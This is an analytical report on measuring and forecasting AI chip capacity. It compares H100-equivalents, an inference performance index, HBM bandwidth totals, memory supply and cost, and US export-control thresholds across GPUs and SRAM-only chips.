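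Growth rates in this unit can describe the total stock of chips or the additions to it. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Juniewicz and You report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total's growth will eventually slow to 2.5-fold a year as well.

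### Comparing two chips by five measures

H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic, and other figures can reverse the ranking of two chips. The table compares the H100 with Groq's SRAM-only LP30. The speeds in it are roofline limits for one user of Llama 3 8B with 8-bit weights and a short context. The model fits on one H100 but needs a pipeline of 17 LP30s.

| Measure | H100 | LP30 | LP30 ÷ H100 |
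|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 1,230 | 0.62 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 156 | 47 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 419 | 17,500 | 42 |
| Tokens per second, per chip used | 419 | 1,030 | 2.5 |

A larger model changes the comparison again. The weights of Llama 3 405B fit on six H100s but need 810 LP30s.

The unit can also hide differences between very similar chips. NVIDIA's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak FLOP/s as the H100, but it has 76% more memory. In the earlier example of Llama 3 8B with 16-bit weights and 8,192-token contexts, the H200 has room for 116 users, compared with 59 on the H100.

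### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index on 9 November. The index compares chips by FLOP/s, memory and communication between chips. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that gains in inference performance can be much larger than gains in FLOP/s.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes the index as a model that holds the workload fixed and scores chips in GB300-equivalents. It uses three related quantities:

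**throughput per chip = requests served at once per chip × tokens per second per request**

If two systems give each user the same speed, the one that can serve more requests at once per chip has the higher throughput. That number depends heavily on how many KV caches fit in memory.

Memory matters most for agents, which take many steps and reread a long history at each one. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that such workloads now dominate inference traffic. Its benchmark has contexts of up to a million tokens, and a system that keeps its KV cache already has more than 95% of the prompt tokens in it.

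For agentic workloads, the index puts the GB300 at roughly 25 times the inference capacity of an H100. It also rates a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack at about 1.9 times a B300 in an eight-GPU server, although the two use the same generation of processor. The table converts these results to H100-equivalents:

| GPU and group size | By 8-bit FLOP/s | By modelled agentic inference |
|---|---|---|
| H100, groups of 8 | 1 | 1 |
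| B300, groups of 8 | about 2.5 | 13 |
| GB300, groups of 72 | 2.5 | 25 |

FLOP/s therefore understates the GB300's advantage by a factor of ten. The index score also applies to a chip in a particular system, so a forecaster who uses it needs to know how many Blackwell GPUs went into racks and how many into small servers.

### How a ratio of 25 can arise

None of the GB300's main specifications is close to 25 times the H100's. It has 2.4 times the bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory. A roofline calculation for Llama 3 405B shows how the ratio of throughput per GPU can be much larger. The table gives the highest throughput per GPU at which every user still gets the minimum speed, with 8-bit weights and caches and 131,072-token contexts. The calculation ignores the time chips spend waiting for each other.

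| Minimum user speed (tokens/s) | H100, groups of 8 | B300, groups of 8 | GB300, groups of 72 | GB300 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33 | 176 | 230 | 7 |
| 50 | 20 | 160 | 228 | 12 |
| 60 | 7.6 | 145 | 227 | 30 |
| 70 | not possible | 132 | 225 | – |

At 60 tokens per second, each pass can take at most 16.7 ms. Eight H100s can read 447 GB in that time. The weights account for 405 GB of this, which leaves enough to read one user's 33.8 GB cache. A GB300 rack can read 9,600 GB in the same time, so the weights use 4% of its bandwidth and the rest can serve 271 users.

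The ratio rises steeply as the required speed approaches the H100 server's limit, and above that limit it has no meaning. A figure of 25 is plausible for long contexts at a high required speed, but it doesn't apply to every use of the two chips. The benefit of the larger group also grows with speed in this example, from 1.3 times at 40 tokens per second to 1.7 times at 70.

Measurements give similar orders of magnitude. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a 20-fold gain over the H100's generation in AA-AgentPerf, which measures how many active agents a system can support. The SemiAnalysis measurements of DeepSeek-R1 mentioned earlier gave a ratio of up to 4.4 for the effect of group size, compared with 1.9 in the index.

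Software updates can quickly make such a score out of date. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) reports that AMD's MI355X served Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, a 19-fold increase after three changes to an open-source serving program.

Storage outside the GPUs also affects capacity. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, which ran 512 coding sessions on eight B300s. When the GPUs could keep old caches on shared solid-state drives, they generated 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour as with HBM alone. Without the drives, 60% of the prefill work was recomputing context the system had already processed. WEKA has an interest in this result, but recomputing lost caches does take GPU time, which figures for the chip alone leave out.

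### Inference capacity has grown faster than compute

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026, 18 November) combined the index with chip sales data and found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. At these rates, inference capacity doubles every 5.5 months and compute every 8.7 months.

A change in the mix of chips can produce such a gap. Suppose all chips are either H100s or GB300s in racks. By the index, a GB300 has ten times as much agentic capacity per FLOP/s as an H100. If the GB300s' share of all FLOP/s rises from 20% to 44%, the average capacity per FLOP/s rises by a factor of 1.77. Combined with the 2.6-fold growth in compute, this makes total agentic capacity grow 4.6-fold.

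This growth slows once the new chips outnumber the old ones. In this example, going from 44% to 100% GB300s would add only another factor of two. After that, inference capacity would grow no faster than compute unless newer chips again improved the ratio. Extending the 4.6-fold rate for several years therefore assumes a series of improvements as large as the one from the H100 to the GB300.

### Counting HBM bandwidth

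Adding up memory bandwidth is a simpler alternative to a performance model. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined HBM bandwidth of about 70 million TB/s, equal to that of 21 million H100s, and that the total has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year.

Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips shipped each quarter by the bandwidth of each chip. It covers NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, and draws the number of chips from a probability distribution to allow for uncertainty. The main difficulty is that NVIDIA's financial reports combine the H100 and the H200, which have different memory. Epoch AI models the H200's share as an S-shaped curve and gives more weight to curves that match six pieces of evidence. The evidence includes estimates that the share was about 5% in the second quarter of 2024, 55% in the fourth quarter and 85% in early 2025.

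The 90% interval is 68 to 75 million TB/s for the total and 4.0 to 4.5 for annual growth. It comes from testing how much the result depends on which variants of each chip customers bought. Uncertainty about shipments and about the estimated bandwidths of Huawei's and Amazon's chips may well be larger. The total also counts chips shipped rather than chips in use, and some may still be in warehouses or already retired.

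This bandwidth total grew 4.1-fold, while H100-equivalents grew 3.3-fold. The difference can show that bandwidth is outgrowing compute only if both estimates cover the same chips over the same period and use the same measure, either the existing stock or everything shipped since a given date.

The count leaves out Groq and Cerebras. Shafiq and Biewer (2026), in *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, point out that HBM bandwidth is the wrong measure for such chips, since a Groq chip has no HBM and instead reads its SRAM at 150 TB/s. They propose modeling each type of chip separately to track its own bottlenecks in design, manufacturing and use.

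Adding SRAM bandwidth to the total for HBM would make that total less useful. At 40,000 TB/s each, 1,750 Groq racks would match all the HBM bandwidth shipped since 2022, but their combined memory would be 224 TB, about as much as 11 Rubin racks have. The Groq racks could run small models extremely fast, but could not replace millions of GPUs serving long contexts.

Even among HBM chips, decode throughput per TB/s of memory bandwidth can vary. In the example with Llama 3 405B at 60 tokens per second, each TB/s produces 2.3 tokens per second in an H100 server and 28 in a GB300 rack. Aggregate bandwidth works best as a rough measure of decode capacity when models are small compared with the memory of each group of chips.

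### Has bandwidth stopped falling behind?

Ma and Patterson report that peak FLOP/s rose 80-fold and bandwidth rose 17-fold from 2012 to 2022, which is 1.55-fold and 1.33-fold growth a year. The next table continues the comparison from the H100 in 2022 to Rubin, which uses HBM4, in 2026. All peak FLOP/s figures are for dense computation.

| Figure per GPU | H100 to GB200 | GB200 to Rubin | H100 to Rubin | Per year |
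|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak | 2.5× | 1.6× | 4.0× | 1.42× |
| 8-bit peak | 2.5× | 3.5× | 8.8× | 1.72× |
| Bandwidth | 2.4× | 2.4× | 5.7× | 1.55× |
| Capacity | 2.3× | 1.5× | 3.6× | 1.38× |

Bandwidth has grown faster than compute at 16 bits, reversing the old trend, while compute is still growing faster at 8 bits. Forecasters who compare a 16-bit peak from 2022 with an 8-bit or 4-bit peak from 2026 will find a much larger gap between compute growth and bandwidth growth, but part of that gap comes from the change of format, which also reduces the number of bytes the chip has to read.

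Bandwidth per GPU grew faster in these four years than in the decade before, partly because HBM4 has a wider interface and partly because the move to two dies per package made room for more stacks. Neither change is easy to repeat every generation, so growth of 1.55-fold a year may not continue into the 2030s.

Memory capacity grew the slowest. Rubin has no more memory than the GB300, but 2.4 times its bandwidth. It can read its memory more often, which raises the speed for each user, but it cannot hold more users' caches. For long contexts, capacity may limit future chips more often than it limits current ones.

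### HBM supply and cost

If the supply of HBM limits production, forecasters have to start from the number of stacks instead of the number of processors:

**GPUs = HBM stacks available ÷ stacks per GPU**

The table shows what chipmakers could build from one million stacks.

| GPU | Stacks each | GPUs | H100-equivalents (8-bit) | Total bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 670,000 |
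| GB300 | 8 | 125,000 | 316,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rubin | 8 | 125,000 | 1,105,000 | 2,400,000 |

Capacity can thus grow even if the supply of stacks is fixed, because each new generation gets more from a stack. But newer stacks also contain more memory, 36 GB in a GB300 or Rubin compared with 16 GB in an H100. If the shortage is in the DRAM itself, bytes are a better unit than stacks. One petabyte of HBM is enough for 12,500 H100s or about 3,500 GB300s. The GB300s would have 70% of the H100s' combined peak FLOP/s and 66% of their bandwidth, but they would run large models much better.

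Packaging, which joins a chip's processor and memory, can also limit capacity. Shafiq and Biewer describe it as a persistent bottleneck for high-end AI chips, so a forecast based on memory stacks is an upper bound.

The effect of HBM prices on the cost of building a chip depends on memory's share of that cost:

**percentage rise in component cost = HBM's share × percentage rise in HBM price**

If HBM made up 40% of a chip's component cost, a 50% rise in HBM's price would raise that cost by 20%. The chip's selling price might rise by more or less than this added cost. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply. Such a shortage can affect the selling price more than component costs do. SRAM-only chips avoid HBM's price and shortages, but they need far more processor area to hold the same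 model.

### Export thresholds

US export rules use both compute and memory bandwidth. They measure compute as Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800. The result is the same at 16 bits, because the peak is half as high.

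Chips below the two limits that Shafiq and Biewer give, a TPP of 21,000 and a DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s, are eligible for case-by-case review of an export licence application. Shafiq and Biewer overstate this when they write that such chips are not subject to export controls. The H200 is below both limits, with 4,800 GB/s of bandwidth, but a January 2026 rule caps its exports to China at 50% of cumulative US sales, according to Epoch AI.

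The figures for other chips in this report give these results:

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (TB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,900 | 5.3 | Yes |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 8 | No |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 19.2 | No |
| d-Matrix Raptor | 80,000 | 100 | No |
| Groq LP30 | 9,800 | No HBM | Yes |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 250,000 | No HBM | No |

Without a bandwidth limit, a chipmaker could comply with a TPP limit by reducing an HBM chip's arithmetic performance while keeping its fast memory. The chip would be poor at training but very good at decode.

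The bandwidth limit doesn't count SRAM, so it has no effect on SRAM-only chips. Raptor's stacked DRAM exceeds the limit 15-fold, while the LP30's SRAM is exempt despite being even faster. The WSE-3 exceeds the TPP limit only because the whole wafer counts as one chip. A product made of many small SRAM chips can stay below both limits and still generate text faster than any GPU.

Extending the limit to SRAM would be difficult because GPUs also contain SRAM that is much faster than their HBM. Regulators would have to count only the memory that holds the model during use, and which memory that is depends on the model and the software. Limits on total quantity are easier to apply. A rack of 256 LP30s has a combined TPP of about 2.5 million, the same as 159 H100s, and a large model needs several racks.

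Shafiq and Biewer also warn that new kinds of chip could train capable systems while staying below the thresholds. The LP30 is a weak example of this risk because it does relatively little arithmetic, which keeps its TPP low but also makes it unattractive for training. TPP measures the chip's value for training reasonably well, but its value for fast inference very poorly.

### Matching the figure to the question

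| Question | Main figures | What else the forecast needs |
|---|---|---|
| How long will a training run take? | Peak FLOP/s × utilisation | Number format, enough memory and network bandwidth |
| How many tokens can a group of chips serve? | Memory bandwidth and capacity | Model, context length, user speed and group size |
| How fast will reinforcement learning run? | Bandwidth and capacity for rollouts, FLOP/s for updates | Share of time spent on each |
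| What is the largest practical model? | Memory per tightly linked group | Bytes per weight and space for caches |
| How fast can one user's answer be? | Synchronisation delay | Number of layers, bandwidth and tokens per pass |
| How much can a company deploy? | Power and cost | Chip supply and power for the whole system |

H100-equivalents are most useful for forecasting training runs, but forecasters must multiply peak FLOP/s by utilisation, the share of the peak that a run achieves. Shafiq and Biewer give a typical range of 35–50% for well-optimised workloads and 10–20% for others. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B. A run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s at 16-bit precision would take 73 days at 40% utilisation and 146 days at 20%.

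Peak FLOP/s can also exaggerate the gain from a new generation. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to twice the performance in training, although Rubin's 8-bit peak is 3.5 times Blackwell's.

A forecast of serving capacity needs to specify a minimum speed per user. In one benchmark result that Nexithon Technologies cites, a Vera Rubin system handled 1,536 requests at once and generated 48,929 tokens per second, or 31.9 per user. With five requests, it gave each user 160.9 tokens per second but generated only 804 in total. The capacity of the same type of system can therefore differ by a factor of 61, depending on the speed users require. A related measure, goodput, counts only the requests per second that meet all the promised response times.

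Forecasters can make such assumptions explicit by choosing one model and workload. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* does this with the model Kimi K2.6 and concludes that, on current trends, a compute shortage is probably near, particularly for long-context agents. A different model could change the date, because the number of tokens the same chips can serve can vary greatly with the model's attention design and number of experts.

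**Reinforcement learning.** Rollouts and weight updates need separate predictions, and the forecaster then adds the two times. If rollouts take 80% of a step and scale with bandwidth, and updates take 20% and scale with the 16-bit peak, going from a GB200 to Rubin makes the whole step about 2.2 times as fast:

**1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 2.4 + 0.2 ÷ 1.6) ≈ 2.2**

**Model size.** SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists memory for each group of directly linked GPUs as well as for each chip. An H100 server has 0.64 TB, and a GB300 rack has 20.7 TB. If half of the memory holds 8-bit weights and the other half holds caches, the server can run a model with 320 billion weights, and the rack can run one with about 10 trillion. Slower networks can connect more chips to run a larger model, but each user's answer then takes longer.

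The maximum speed at which one user can receive output depends largely on the synchronisation delay within a single system, so the total bandwidth or FLOP/s of all the chips in a country doesn't predict it. SemiAnalysis reports that, because of this delay, leading AI companies are considering Cerebras and Groq systems for uses such as live voice conversation, even though GPUs perform better at high throughput.

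**Total deployment.** Power is useful for forecasting because companies often announce data centres in megawatts or gigawatts, but chips become more efficient over time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its compute grew around fourfold a year. Each watt therefore delivered about a third more compute every year.

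The power figure per chip also has to include the rest of the system. At Hadidi's 1.8 kW per Rubin GPU, one gigawatt could supply about 556,000 GPUs. The Vera Rubin system in NVIDIA's November benchmark used 100.9 kW for 32 GPUs, or about 3.2 kW each. At that rate, one gigawatt could supply about 317,000.

Accounting for cost can change the ranking again. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the computing performance of the chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. For the last quarter of 2025, it gives 1.00 for the H100 and H200, 2.33 for the GB300, 4.38 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 5.88 for Google's TPU v6e. These ratios are for computing performance, so they don't show which chip generates the cheapest tokens.

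Benchmarks that include price come closer to answering that question. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Amazon's newer Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 on a model with 744 billion weights, but the GB300 produced its first token sooner. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), which tests GPUs alongside chips from Cerebras and Tenstorrent, likewise found that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same".
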